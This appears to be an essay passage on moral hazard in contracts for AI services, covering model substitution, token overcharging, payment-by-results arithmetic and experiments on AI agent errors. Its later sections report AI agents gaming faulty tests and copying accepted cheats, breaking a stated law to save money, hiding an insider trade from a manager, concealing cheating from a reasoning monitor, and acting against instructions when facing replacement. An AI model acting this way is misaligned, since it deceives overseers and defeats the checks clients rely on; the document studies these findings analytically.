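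The provider can also change the model without changing the product's name. Barzel expected sellers to keep the quality of branded goods steady so that buyers wouldn't have to inspect them again. An AI agent's quality can change with each update. The change is usually for the better, but even a client with years of good experience may know little about how the current version handles an unusual return.

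### Replaceable versions and repeat business

The threat to stop ordering works only on a supplier that expects enough future orders. In the earlier example of repeat business, the client could afford a price that made honesty more profitable than cheating when each job had a 10 percent chance of being the last. When that chance was 50 percent, the price needed was more than the $100 the work was worth.

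Suppose the shop's relationship with its provider has a 10 percent chance of ending after each job, but the model version has a 50 percent chance of being gone by the next one. A contractor with the version's odds would expect too few future orders to resist cutting corners. The version, however, isn't paid and loses nothing when the shop leaves, so the condition doesn't apply to it. The condition does apply to the provider, which is paid for every job under every version and can spend more or less on testing and computing.

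The provider has this incentive only if clients blame the company for its old versions' faults. If they forgive everything when a new version comes out, a provider that skimps loses only the orders it would have received before the next release. Its chance of "the last job" is then effectively 50 percent too, and no price up to $100 will keep it honest. A client that wants its threat to work should therefore hold a provider's failures against it even after the faulty version is gone. But when choosing a version for the next job, the client should give more weight to how that version performs now.

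### Ratings and benchmark scores for AI agents

Clients may be more candid about software than about people, because an AI agent has no livelihood to lose from a bad rating. Filippas and colleagues expect ratings to be less inflated for products such as films. Still, clients who know that a small company depends on its reviews may hesitate to criticize its product.

Even so, AI products get high ratings. On G2 (2026), a site where businesses review software, tools for building AI agents average 4.5 out of 5. G2 classes 91 percent of the year's verified reviews in this category as positive or balanced. Toolradar's *AI Agents Tools Statistics 2026* (2026), which combines ratings from several review sites, reports an average of 4.36 for AI agent tools across about 121,000 reviews, but only 338 of the 1,097 tools it tracks have a rating.

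These averages don't show inflation, which is a change over time. Buyers who like a product may also be more likely to review it than buyers who give up on it. Buyers on both sites rate whole products, whereas clients in labor markets rate finished jobs, so the figures are weak evidence of how often an AI agent does a job properly.

Using the freelancers' rating form for AI agents would also give too little weight to how well they do the work. On the platform that Filippas and colleagues studied, skills and quality of work make up only 40 percent of the rating. Availability, keeping to schedule, communication and cooperation make up the rest. An AI agent that is always available, prompt and polite could get 5 stars on those four and 3.8 overall, even if the client gave it only 2 stars each for skills and quality. Ratings also come too early to catch some faults. The shop discovered its refund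 problem after a month, when the 14-day feedback period would have ended.

Benchmark scores can also mislead clients, even though they don't depend on a rater's kindness. In METR's study of coding tasks, project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. A client could still use the scores to choose between AI agents if those that scored higher also did better on real jobs, but METR's study included only five models, too few to establish how reliably that happens. Scores are also less useful when every model does well, as on the visible tests that Zhao and colleagues used. Five-star ratings have the same problem when nearly every freelancer has them.

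*Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (Kim, Salemi and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging AI agents partly by how many users they keep and what share of a simulated market they win. Unlike a single accuracy score, these measures would reflect repeated use. But the paper sets out a method and a research agenda, and gives no evidence that agents with high benchmark scores keep their clients. Keeping clients is also an imperfect measure of quality, because a shop that hasn't noticed an agent's mistakes with refunds may keep using it.

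The shop can learn more from its own record. Suppose it thinks an AI agent is equally likely to get 5 percent or 20 percent of jobs wrong, and it thoroughly checks ten jobs at $120 each, for a total of $1,200. If its checks catch every error, an agent with a 5 percent error rate has about a 60 percent chance of getting all ten right, and an agent with a 20 percent error rate has about an 11 percent chance. Ten correct jobs would raise the shop's confidence that its agent has the lower error rate from 50 to about 85 percent.

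An update to the model makes that evidence less reliable, but the shop can save the ten orders with their correct results and give them to the new version for $5 each. A freelancer would charge full price to repeat old work. If a program can compare the results, the whole trial costs little more than $50. The shop should keep the orders private, like any hidden test, and add a new one whenever it finds a fault.

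## Formal models of contracts for AI services

Even a client that tests every new version of an AI agent can't see how the provider's computers handle its jobs. Economists and computer scientists have begun to model contracts for this situation, and in most of their models the provider is the party whose actions are hidden. The provider wants revenue, and it can secretly run a cheaper model or bill for unnecessary computation.

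*Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (2025) instead describes AI agents themselves as having an incentive to write long answers so that they can charge more, but the provider collects the money.

A formal model shows what follows from stated incentives. For example, it can show which contract leads a provider to do good work if the provider cares only about profit and the client can measure success, but it can't show that any real provider cheats.

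### Payment by the token

Providers commonly charge by the token, a word or part of a word that the model reads or writes. *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) explains why this creates moral hazard. The provider and customer agree on a price per token in advance, so the provider earns more if it secretly answers with a model that is cheaper to run. One bad answer is little evidence that the provider has done this, because even the best model sometimes gives one.

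The provider can also misreport the number of tokens, because the same text can be divided into tokens in more than one way. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, give the example of a model that writes "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider could report four tokens, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much for the same word.

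If the provider had to reveal how likely the model was to produce each token, the client could rule out the most implausible ways of dividing the text into tokens. But Artola Velasco and colleagues wrote a program that finds plausible divisions with more tokens, and running it costs less than the provider gains by overcharging. They show that if the price of a text is the sum of the prices of its tokens, only a price proportional to the number of characters removes the incentive to misreport. The client can count characters itself. The provider could still pad its answers or use a cheaper model.

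A subscription has the opposite problem. The provider earns nothing extra from a long answer, but *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) points out that the provider can save money by delivering lower quality.

### Detecting a substituted model

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested several ways for a client to find out whether a provider runs the model it advertises. They trained programs to distinguish text written by four models from text written by compressed versions of those models, which cost less to run. The programs were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Asking a model what it is didn't help much either, because models rarely identified their own size correctly and a provider can instruct them to give a false name.

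The compressed models also scored nearly as well as the originals on most benchmarks, so a client might lose little from that kind of substitution. A provider that uses a much weaker model can recognize well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the promised model. It can also mix answers from the two models. When the provider substituted only a fifth of the answers, a statistical comparison of outputs detected the substitution no better than chance.

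Two other methods work better but need the provider's help. If the provider reveals the probabilities the model assigned to each token, the client can compare them with those from its own copy of the model, but clients have no copy of most commercial models. The provider could also use secure hardware that proves which model is running. In a test with 64 simultaneous requests, using this hardware reduced the text produced per second by less than 3 percent.

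Evidence of substitution comes mainly from unofficial resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested 24 services from three popular resellers that claimed to offer well-known models, and 11 failed a test of the model's identity. One Google model answered about 84 percent of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own service but about 37 percent through the resellers. These identity tests can be wrong, and they don't show whether a substitution was deliberate. The results also don't show how the large AI developers treat their direct customers.

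Clients can check some aspects of a service without the provider's help. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (*Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?*, 2026) studied resellers that let clients pay for more "reasoning effort", meaning more computation before the model answers. They sent each reseller the same puzzle twice, in random order, once at the level they had paid for and once at a lower level. If the reseller treats both requests alike, each answer is equally likely to be the better one, so the higher level would win seven times in a row by chance less than 1 percent of the time.

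Six of the seven resellers failed this test on at least one model. Some reduced the effort on expensive requests, which is profitable when the client pays a fixed amount. Others increased it on cheap requests, which is profitable when the reseller adds a markup to each token. Passing the test does not rule out reduced effort, because a reseller that cuts the highest level to a medium one could still beat a low level.

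### Paying for success

A client that can't see which model the provider used can pay for results instead of paying a flat fee. Suppose a large model costs the provider $10 per job and succeeds 90 percent of the time, while a small one costs $1 and succeeds 70 percent of the time. A success is worth $100 to the client and a failure is worth nothing. After the provider's costs, the two sides together gain an average of $80 per job from the large model and $69 from the small one. But under a flat fee of any size, the provider keeps $9 more per job by using the small model.

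Now suppose the client pays the provider a share b of the value of each success. The provider expects to earn 90b − 10 with the large model and 70b − 1 with the small one. It chooses the large model only if

90b − 10 ≥ 70b − 1

which means that b must be at least 0.45. The table compares this with other terms, in dollars per job, assuming that a provider with nothing to gain either way uses the large model.

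| Terms | Provider's profit with the large model | Provider's profit with the small model | Model used | Client's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 per job | 5 | 14 | Small | 55 |
| 15 per success, nothing for a failure | 3.50 | 9.50 | Small | 59.50 |
| 45 per success, nothing for a failure | 30.50 | 30.50 | Large | 49.50 |
| 19.50 per success, and the provider pays 25.50 per failure | 5 | 5 | Large | 75 |

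A money-back guarantee at the ordinary price of $15 is therefore not enough. Paying $45 per success gets the client the better model but leaves the client worse off than paying $15 for the small one. The last contract solves this by making the provider pay for failures. Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen rule out such penalties by assuming, as is standard in this literature, that money flows only from the client to the provider.

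The required payment per success is the extra cost of the better model divided by the extra chance that the client judges its work a success, here $9/0.20, or $45. An unreliable test raises this payment. If the client's test passes every success but also half the failures, the large model passes 95 percent of the time and the small one 85 percent. The client must then pay $90 per pass, or $85.50 per job on average, and keeps $4.50 of the $90 the work is worth.

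The client may not know the provider's costs either. Saig and colleagues show how to design a contract using only an upper limit on the cost difference. In the example, a client who knows only that the large model costs at most $12 more would pay $60 per success.

### Choosing a model and how long to run it

Sreenivas and Larson, in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, let the provider choose both a model and the number of tokens it spends on a job. In the basic version, a model that uses x tokens has an accuracy of

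M(1 − e^(−kx))

where M is the highest accuracy it can reach and k is how quickly it approaches that level. The client pays the provider a share of the value of its accuracy. As the share rises, the provider typically starts with the weaker model and spends more tokens on it, then switches to the stronger one at a certain threshold.

Sreenivas and Larson fitted these curves to real models. For two sizes of Meta's Llama model on math problems, they put the threshold at a share of 36.7 percent. Their fitted figures imply about 47 percent accuracy just below the threshold and 70 percent just above it, so a client that offers slightly less than the threshold gets much worse work. The client does best by offering just enough to make the provider switch.

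They tested six pairings of models on the math problems. In four, the predicted threshold was between 26 and 73 percent. In the other two, one model was always more profitable, the weaker in one pairing and the stronger in the other. Learning programs acting as the provider learned by trial and error which model was more profitable, and their thresholds were typically within 10 to 15 percent of the predictions.

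These tests support the mathematics, but they don't show how companies behave. The provider was a program built to maximize its reward, and for most pairings Sreenivas and Larson chose the stronger model's cost so that a threshold would exist. The main formal model also assumes that checking accuracy is free, which is reasonable for math problems with an answer key but not for most work that clients buy.

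### Paying for a closer look

When checking is expensive, it can use up everything the client would gain from better work. *Clause for Concern* (Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues) gives an example in which good work costs the provider $1 and is worth $2 to the client, while bad work costs nothing and is worth nothing. The client can tell them apart only by paying $1 for an inspection. It gets bad work unless it inspects, but inspecting leaves it with no gain, because it spends $1 on the inspection and $1 on the provider for work worth $2.

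A client can save money by starting with a cheap check, such as whether a program runs, before deciding whether to pay for a more thorough one, such as having a programmer read the code. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies contracts that specify when to do the second check and how much to pay the provider afterwards. Finding the best such contract is computationally intractable in general but feasible when the provider has only a few models to choose from.

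They applied the idea to data on answers from three OpenAI models. The cheap check was whether an answer had more than 250 characters, and the expensive one was a human comparison with another model's answer. Under the best contract, the client uses the human comparison only for short answers and pays $0.47 for each one that wins. It pays $0.03 for each long answer without a comparison. Assuming a winning answer is worth $2, the client gains $1.00 per answer, 14 percent more than under the best contract without this choice.

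Answer length was a useful signal partly because one of the cheaper models tended to write longer answers than the most expensive one. Like the redness of Barzel's apples, it might not stay useful, because a provider could easily tell the cheaper model to be brief.

Random inspection can save even more, at least in theory. Suppose that checking whether a job succeeded costs $20 in the 45 percent example. Checking every job would cost more than the $11 that the large model adds. But the client could check one job in ten, pay $450 for each success it finds, and pay nothing for the other jobs. The provider would have the same average income and the same reason to use the large model, while the checks would cost only $2 per job. If the client checked one job in a thousand and paid $45,000 for each success it found, the checks would cost 2 cents per job.

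Few providers would accept such a contract, and a client that owed $45,000 for a job worth $100 would have a strong reason to skip the check. Saig and colleagues therefore consider more realistic rules. Under one, the client can't commit to a rate of inspection. Under another, an inspection can lower the payment but not raise it. Under this second rule, a client that checked half the jobs in the example would have to pay $90 for every unchecked job and every checked success. It would spend less on checks but pay the provider far more.

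### When the client can leave

Most AI services have no fixed end date, and clients can stop using them at any time. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) shows that this can undermine contracts that would otherwise work.

Suppose a client pays $45 per success but needs only one, such as the proof of a particular theorem, and leaves after getting it. The provider receives $45 whichever model it uses. If attempts are independent, the large model needs 1.11 attempts on average, costing $11.11, while the small one needs 1.43, costing $1.43. The provider therefore uses the small model, even though 45 percent was enough to prevent this when the number of jobs was fixed.

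A contract that pays a large sum only if every job succeeds doesn't work either, but for a different reason. If the client leaves after the first failure, the provider never gets paid, so it has no reason to spend money on the better model.

Velasevic and colleagues propose paying the provider once, when the client leaves, if the provider's record is at least as likely with the better model as with the worse one. In the example, a failure is three times as likely with the small model, and a success is only 9/7 times as likely with the large one, so a provider with one failure needs five successes to get paid. The payment must be large enough to make the better model worthwhile for the provider, whatever rule the client uses to decide when to leave.

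If the client leaves after the first failure, an honest provider that always uses the large model still goes unpaid 41 percent of the time through bad luck. The client can make the condition more lenient but must then offer a larger payment. Velasevic and colleagues assume that the client has enough bargaining power to set these terms, and they leave out competition between providers.

### Employees who hand work to AI

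Even if a provider is honest, the person using its AI agent may not check the work. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models an employee who decides whether to hand a job to an AI system and how carefully to check the result. If he finds an error, he does the job himself. His employer sees only the outcome, and gains more from a success and loses more from a failure than he does.

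The table uses the values in the paper's main illustration and assumes doing the job by hand takes the employee 2 units of effort, while using AI takes none.

| What the employee does | Success rate | Employee's gain | Employer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the job by hand | 75% | 2.5 | 6.9 |
| Accepts the AI's work unchecked | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Checks the AI's work, if he is good at it | 80% | 4.1 | 8.6 |

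When an employee is good at checking AI's work, his use of AI benefits both him and his employer. An employee who is very bad at checking finds it isn't worth the effort and accepts the AI's work as it is, so his employer's gain falls from 6.9 to 4.9.

Cheaper AI can therefore lower the quality of work. If using the AI cost the bad checker 1 unit per job, he would get 2.1 by accepting its work and 2.5 by working by hand, so he would hand the job over only once the AI became cheap enough. He wouldn't have to be lazy or trust the AI too much to do this, since he knows exactly how often it fails.

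Huang and colleagues find that such changes happen suddenly. In their basic model, an employee who gains from delegating one job gains from delegating all of them, so two employees with nearly the same skills can work in completely different ways. They use the model to show that AI can reduce quality in this way, not how often it does. The employer can respond as it would with any human worker, by increasing what the employee loses from a failure. If the bad checker lost more than 12 units from a failure instead of 6, he would go back to doing the job by hand.

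### Who sets the terms

In standard contract theory, the client designs the contract. Artola Velasco and colleagues point out that with AI services the provider usually sets the price scheme and the client has little influence over it. *Teaming Up with AI* predicts that if a few providers dominate the market, only clients with enough market power will be able to negotiate payment by results. But providers might also offer such terms to attract clients.

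Payment by results also leaves the provider with an uncertain bill for computation. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) finds that the number of tokens AI agents use on coding tasks varies widely and is hard to predict. It concludes that charging by use will probably remain the most practical option until providers can estimate costs better in advance.

Parties other than the client and the provider may have a stake in the work. In *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, Stocker and Lehr (2025) warn that developers, platforms and advertisers can shape what an AI agent does, often without the client's knowledge. They call these parties "shadow principals".

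Such influence could defeat a contract that would otherwise work. Suppose an advertiser pays the provider $5 per job to steer an AI agent toward its products, and the steering lowers the large model's success rate from 90 to 85 percent. If the client pays $45 per success, the provider loses $2.25 per job from the client but gains $5 from the advertiser. To offset the advertiser's payment, the client would have to pay $100 per success, which is the full value of a success to the client.

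## Experiments on whether AI errors fit the moral hazard model

In most of these contract models, the provider is the party that may cut corners. Some researchers also apply moral hazard theory to the AI agent itself. If the theory fits, a client can get better work by increasing rewards or penalties or by inspecting more often, as it could with a human contractor. Otherwise, the client will waste money on incentives when it needs clearer instructions or a better model.

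### Four explanations for the same fault

Suppose an AI agent writes the online shop's discount code and gets the refunds wrong. It may have skipped a test because it expected nobody to notice, which would be moral hazard. The job may have been too hard, or the agent may not have known how the shop handles returns. Or its training may have rewarded code for passing tests that never covered cases like this. The faulty code could look the same in all four cases, but each explanation leads to different predictions.

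| Explanation | What should reduce the errors | Where the errors should gather |
|---|---|---|
| Moral hazard | Higher pay or stakes, or more inspection | In work the AI agent expects nobody to check |
| Lack of ability | A better model or more computation | In the hardest jobs |
| Missing knowledge | A fuller explanation from the client | In jobs that depend on unwritten rules |
| Faulty training rewards | Different training | Where the training measure was weak |

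Inspection reduces the errors that reach the client under every explanation, because checkers correct what they find. Only moral hazard predicts that the AI agent itself will make fewer errors because it expects a check. A client that sees only corrected work can't tell whether the agent made fewer errors or the checkers corrected them. *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that gets two thirds of its work right and a reviewer who catches 70 percent of the errors. The delivered work is right 90 percent of the time, which makes the system look much more accurate than it is. To test any of the four explanations, the client must record errors before anyone corrects them.

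### Training rewards as a kind of pay

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) argues that the moral hazard model does apply when one AI agent assigns work to others. The supervisor doesn't see everything the other agents have read, can't interpret the calculations inside them, and may not see their reasoning. The argument also requires that some agents' goals differ from the supervisor's, so the paper cites simulations in which models acted against their instructions after learning that they were about to be replaced.

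Hidden actions alone are weak evidence of moral hazard, since a faulty calculator's workings are hidden too. The argument depends on the AI's goals conflicting with those of the person delegating the work, and the researchers deliberately built that conflict into the simulations.

Training is a more ordinary source of conflict. Developers train a model by scoring its behavior, and the score works somewhat like pay. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the scoring rule, called a reward function, to an incomplete contract. Designers leave things out of reward functions for the same reasons clients leave things out of contracts. When OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, it circled around targets that earned points and never finished the race.

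Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield link this to multitask distortion. The designer of a self-driving car can easily reward it for arriving quickly, but not for making room for other drivers. A strong reward for speed may therefore make the car less likely to make room, and the designer may do better with a weaker one. Similarly, the online shop did best without a bonus for features.

They acknowledge that people bring their own interests to a job, whereas designers choose an AI system's goal. But a conflict still arises if the stated reward differs from what people want, because the system then pursues the reward at their expense. This explains how an AI agent can neglect unmeasured work without wanting money or leisure.

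A client may not be able to correct the neglect by changing what it pays. A tree planter works faster on a piece rate because he responds to his current pay. But the developer has usually finished training the model before the shop places its order, and the shop's payment doesn't affect the training score. A model that learned to aim for passing tests may keep doing so whatever the shop offers.

### What an AI agent has to lose

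In the standard model, taking care must be a burden for the contractor. Rauba and colleagues illustrate this with a gold miner who works hard only if a good find earns him a large enough bonus. If the miner didn't mind the effort, the employer wouldn't need to offer a bonus.

An AI agent is close to that last case, because the provider pays for the computation. Training could still give it a habit of stopping early, for instance by rewarding short answers. The agent would then look lazy, but offering it a bonus would not change the habit.

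Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2026) examines which legal and economic remedies still work despite this difference. Incentives work through self-interest, and Kolt finds only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents have any. Fines, prison and disgrace don't deter a system that doesn't value money, freedom or reputation. Developers could try to build in such interests, but an agent that valued its own money might put it ahead of the client's, and one that valued its freedom might resist being shut down.

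An AI agent can be disloyal even without interests of its own. Kolt points out that for-profit companies build the most advanced agents, and that an agent might, for example, use a client's confidential information to train new models. In that case, the company has the motive, and it can be deterred by a fine.

Kolt argues that human contractors often cause harm through disloyalty, whereas AI agents often cause it through incompetence. This correction is useful, but "incompetence" covers two problems with different remedies. A customer service system that misstates a company's policy may have reasoned badly about the policy or never seen it. More computation could help with bad reasoning but not with missing information.

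Some remedies work regardless of motive. Cutting off an AI agent's access stops further losses even if it punishes nobody, though Kolt warns that this may be expensive when important work depends on the system. Monitoring can also reveal faults, but AI agents may work too fast for people to follow.

An employer may also learn less from comparing several AI agents than from comparing several people. If one tree planter has a slow day while the others do well, his employer may suspect he eased off. Copies of one model share the same training, so they may all misread an order in the same way, and their agreement is weak evidence that the work is right.

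### A promised bonus and a bigger budget

In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) tested whether promises or resources improve an AI agent's work. The experiment used 60 office tasks, 15 each in scheduling, combining data from tables, answering questions about documents, and planning. A program could check the answers. Each task had a version with neutral instructions and one with a message saying that the agent's bonus and continued employment depended on success.

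In half of the 240 runs, a small model had one attempt. In the other half, the system sent the more valuable tasks to a larger model with a bigger computing budget, checked every answer, and allowed one retry after a failure.

| Tasks completed correctly | Small model, one attempt | More resources |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral instructions | 54 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Promise of a bonus | 52 of 60 | 60 of 60 |

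The promise had no detectable effect. Chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as that between 54 and 52 about 62 percent of the time. The extra resources raised success on scheduling, the hardest kind of task, from 60 to 100 percent under neutral instructions. They also made the average task 4.8 times as expensive, assuming the larger model costs four times as much per token.

These results fit a lack of ability better than a lack of motivation, but the evidence against a lack of motivation is weak. The small model failed only six tasks under neutral instructions. The promise's effect would have been statistically significant by the usual standard only if it had fixed all six without spoiling any others, so the experiment could hardly have detected a benefit. The runs with more resources differed in four ways at once, so the experiment doesn't show whether the larger model,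 the computing budget, the checking or the retry made the difference.

The message also promised something the model could not receive. Su argues that words about a bonus change neither what an AI agent can do nor what it gets, and proposes rewarding it with computing budget and permissions instead. In a simulation, a system built on this idea more than doubled the return on computing costs. But Su programmed the simulated agent to dislike effort, so the simulation can't show whether real agents do. Even in the simulation, changing the size of the bonus had no significant effect, while cutting the agent's permissions to the lowest working level reduced the return by three quarters.

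The same experiment shows how a provider's moral hazard can look like a model's lack of ability. At the assumed prices, a provider that secretly used the small model would save about four fifths of the cost, and the client would see only that the AI agent struggled with scheduling.

### Fines that somebody else pays

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested higher stakes more directly. They asked twelve models to choose a printer toner supplier for a company. The cheapest supplier with an environmental certificate charged $5,200, while the cheapest without one charged $2,800 and delivered sooner. They instructed the models to watch costs but also stated that the law required certified suppliers.

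When the instructions didn't mention a fine, ten of the twelve models always obeyed the law. Okamoto and colleagues then added to the instructions that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. Five models still obeyed every time, but Google's Gemini 3 Flash obeyed only 34 percent of the time and its Gemma 4 only 48 percent. When an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200, Gemini 3 Flash again always obeyed.

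Breaking the law saved the company $2,400. If "unlikely" means a 10 percent chance of being fined and "likely" means 70 percent, the expected fine was $240 in the first case and $5,040 in the second, where the fine was also larger. A company that cared only about money would break the law in the first case and obey it in the second, as Gemini did. Small fines have backfired with people too. In a study by Gneezy and Rustichini that Okamoto and colleagues cite, parents collected their children late more often after a daycare center introduced a fine, apparently because they treated it as a price.

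Gemini responded to the company's stakes and had none of its own. The company would keep the saving and pay the fine. A model that breaks a rule to save its client money has put the client's goals in the wrong order, which is a different problem from moral hazard.

The models also rarely concealed what they were doing, whereas a contractor who skips a test would not normally tell the client. In 96 percent of 6,743 violations, the model mentioned the rule it was breaking.

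Clearer orders helped many of the models obey the law. Gemma obeyed every time when told that the law required certified suppliers, but only 32 percent of the time when given just a description of the regulation. But with the milder wording, the small fine and an urgent deadline, no model obeyed more than 9 percent of the time. Adding an order to follow the law regardless of what the user asked fully restored obedience only in Qwen 3.5 Flash. Each combination had at most 25 trials, so the individual percentages are rough, but the deadline affected all twelve models.

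### Cheating that AI agents copy

If the moral hazard model applies, AI agents should also cheat more when they learn that inspection is weak. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this with programming problems from the benchmark by Zhong and colleagues, in which a faulty test makes it impossible to pass honestly. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told the agents to stop and explain if they could not finish.

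Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7 percent of the time when it worked alone. When Vaid added a sentence to tell the AI agents that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without the sentence. In other experiments, AI agents could read a record of their teammates' work. Of those that saw a cheat the system had accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

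A dishonest contractor would respond the same way to news that inspectors are easy to fool. But he would also stop using a trick once inspectors rejected it, and many of the AI agents didn't. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and the AI agents that then saw those cheats in the record still cheated in 59 of 172 cases. In another, the rate of copying fell from 96 to 68 percent when the agents saw a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater.

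Vaid suggests two explanations for why AI agents copy cheats. An accepted cheat may act as permission, or it may just show the AI agent a method that works. Changing only the label on a cheat changed how often AI agents copied it, which supports the first explanation. AI agents also copied rejected cheats, which supports the second. Under either explanation, an AI agent could copy a cheat without gaining anything from acceptance, though a model that learned in training to seek passing scores may treat acceptance as a goal.

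The habit also depended on the record the AI agent could see. Of the AI agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70 percent cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh AI agent took over with only the first one's notes, the corresponding rates were 39 and 32 percent. A warning from an honest teammate, which threatened no penalty, reduced cheating from 54 to 18 of 84 AI agents when the record didn't show whether the system had accepted the cheat. Once the system had accepted it, 82 percent cheated despite a warning.

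Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. None of the models stood to earn anything, so differences in training are a more likely cause than differences in incentives. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. The results don't show how often AI agents cheat when an honest solution is available.

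### Conduct that depends on the audience

If AI agents behave worse when nobody is watching, that would be stronger evidence of moral hazard. In an early experiment in *Of Models and Tin Men*, Phelps and Ranson (2023) had an AI shopping assistant choose a car for a customer who preferred an electric one. The instructions also told the assistant that it was deeply committed to Shell Oil's profits. They varied whether the customer, the company, both or neither would see the assistant's explanation of its choice. In a second scenario, a customer's wish for a Nazi propaganda film conflicted with OpenAI's ethical guidelines.

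In 960 trials with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both models sometimes overrode the wishes of someone they were supposed to serve. GPT-3.5 responded more to changes in who would see its explanation, while GPT-4 stuck more rigidly to its earlier training. The experiment shows that a model can act on a conflict of interest described in its instructions, but not that it has such a conflict when doing ordinary work.

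A later experiment came closer to hidden misconduct. Okamoto and colleagues describe how Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn put GPT-4 in charge of trading shares and had its manager press for better results. The model made an illegal trade using inside information and then hid its reasons from the manager. Strong prohibitions made this less common but didn't eliminate it.

Training can also teach a model to hide its cheating. Vaid recounts that Baker and colleagues used a monitor to look for signs of cheating in a model's written reasoning. When they made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intent. This is the closest parallel to a contractor who learns what inspectors look for. However, the penalty worked through training, and a client who only threatens an AI agent with a penalty doesn't retrain it.

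Omissions in an AI agent's reports can also look like concealment. For example, an agent might hand in a job without mentioning that a missing file blocked part of it. If telling the agent to report such obstacles stopped the omissions, a poor reporting habit would be a more likely cause than a wish to deceive, because the instruction would not change what the agent stood to gain.

Experiments are also harder to interpret when models recognize that they are being tested. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test resembles a worker who is careful only around inspectors, but training could produce the same pattern by rewarding good behavior mainly in situations that look like tests. Okamoto and colleagues set their task in a realistic office chat to make it look less like a test. This makes their results more relevant to ordinary work, but it doesn't measure how much a model's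 behavior changes when it suspects a test.

### People with something to gain

The people who use AI agents do have wages and reputations, and delegation can make it easier for them to behave badly. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis and colleagues gave people tasks in which they could earn more by cheating. People asked machines for more cheating when they could set a general goal or choose training examples instead of giving explicit instructions. Machines were also far more likely than human helpers to carry out fully dishonest instructions.

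In these experiments, the person giving the orders had the motive, and the AI removed an obstacle to acting on it. An employee who wants a false expense report may hesitate to ask a colleague for one, and the colleague may refuse. Similarly, in the toner experiment, when a manager gave the AI agent general permission to choose any supplier, compliance with the law fell to zero in 15 of 48 combinations of model and fine level.

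People can also shirk when they check an AI system's work. In the model by Huang and colleagues, an employee may accept the work unchecked because finding its errors isn't worth his effort. The legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price, whom Kolt cites, raise a further problem, that people must monitor systems developers built to outperform them. An employee may therefore miss errors because he is careless or because he can't recognize them.

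An employer can begin to separate these causes by planting a few known faults in the work. If the employee finds more of them after she raises the penalty for missing one, he had probably been careless. If he misses the same faults however high the penalty, he needs training or a better tool.

### Finding the cause of an error

The experiments support different explanations for different errors. Moral hazard fits the provider and the employee, who gain something by taking less care. The other three explanations usually fit the AI agent's own errors better than moral hazard does.

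| Error | Explanation that fits best | What the client can change |
|---|---|---|
| The AI agent fails mainly on the hardest tasks | Lack of ability | The model or the computing budget |
| It breaks a rule that nobody wrote down | Missing knowledge | The explanation |
| It breaks a stated rule to save the client money | Unclear priorities, a form of missing knowledge | The order of priorities, with a person deciding urgent cases |
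| It passes a test without doing the job | Faulty training rewards, made worse by examples of accepted cheating | The model, the tests and the examples it sees |
| The provider secretly uses a cheaper model | The provider's moral hazard | The provider's contract |
| An employee approves work without checking it | The employee's moral hazard | What he loses by missing a fault |

The shop can investigate its refund fault by repeating the order with changes. Suppose it runs the original order 20 times, then 20 times with each of three changes: warning the AI agent that an expert will inspect the code, switching to a larger model, and adding a sentence explaining that refunds must reflect discounts. An automated test counts the faulty results.

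| Version of the order | Faulty results in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Original | 12 |
| With a warning of inspection | 12 |
| With a larger model | 10 |
| With a sentence about refunds | 1 |

These invented results would point to missing knowledge. At $5 a run, the 80 runs would cost $400, or somewhat more if the larger model is expensive. A human contractor would charge far more to do the same job 80 times and would remember the earlier attempts.

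## Trials of AI agents on paid work and the cost of checking it

A program could check whether the shop's refund order was handled correctly. But no automated test can determine whether a floor plan, advertisement or product design is good enough for a client to pay for. Researchers have therefore begun giving AI agents projects that clients once commissioned from people, and asking human judges whether a client would accept the results.

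### Repeating 240 freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 240 projects together worth $143,991. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, built it with Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers. Most of the projects came from freelancers on Upwork, the successor to the oDesk marketplace where Pallais ran her hiring experiment. They include animations, 3D models, games, music and data analysis. The median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200.

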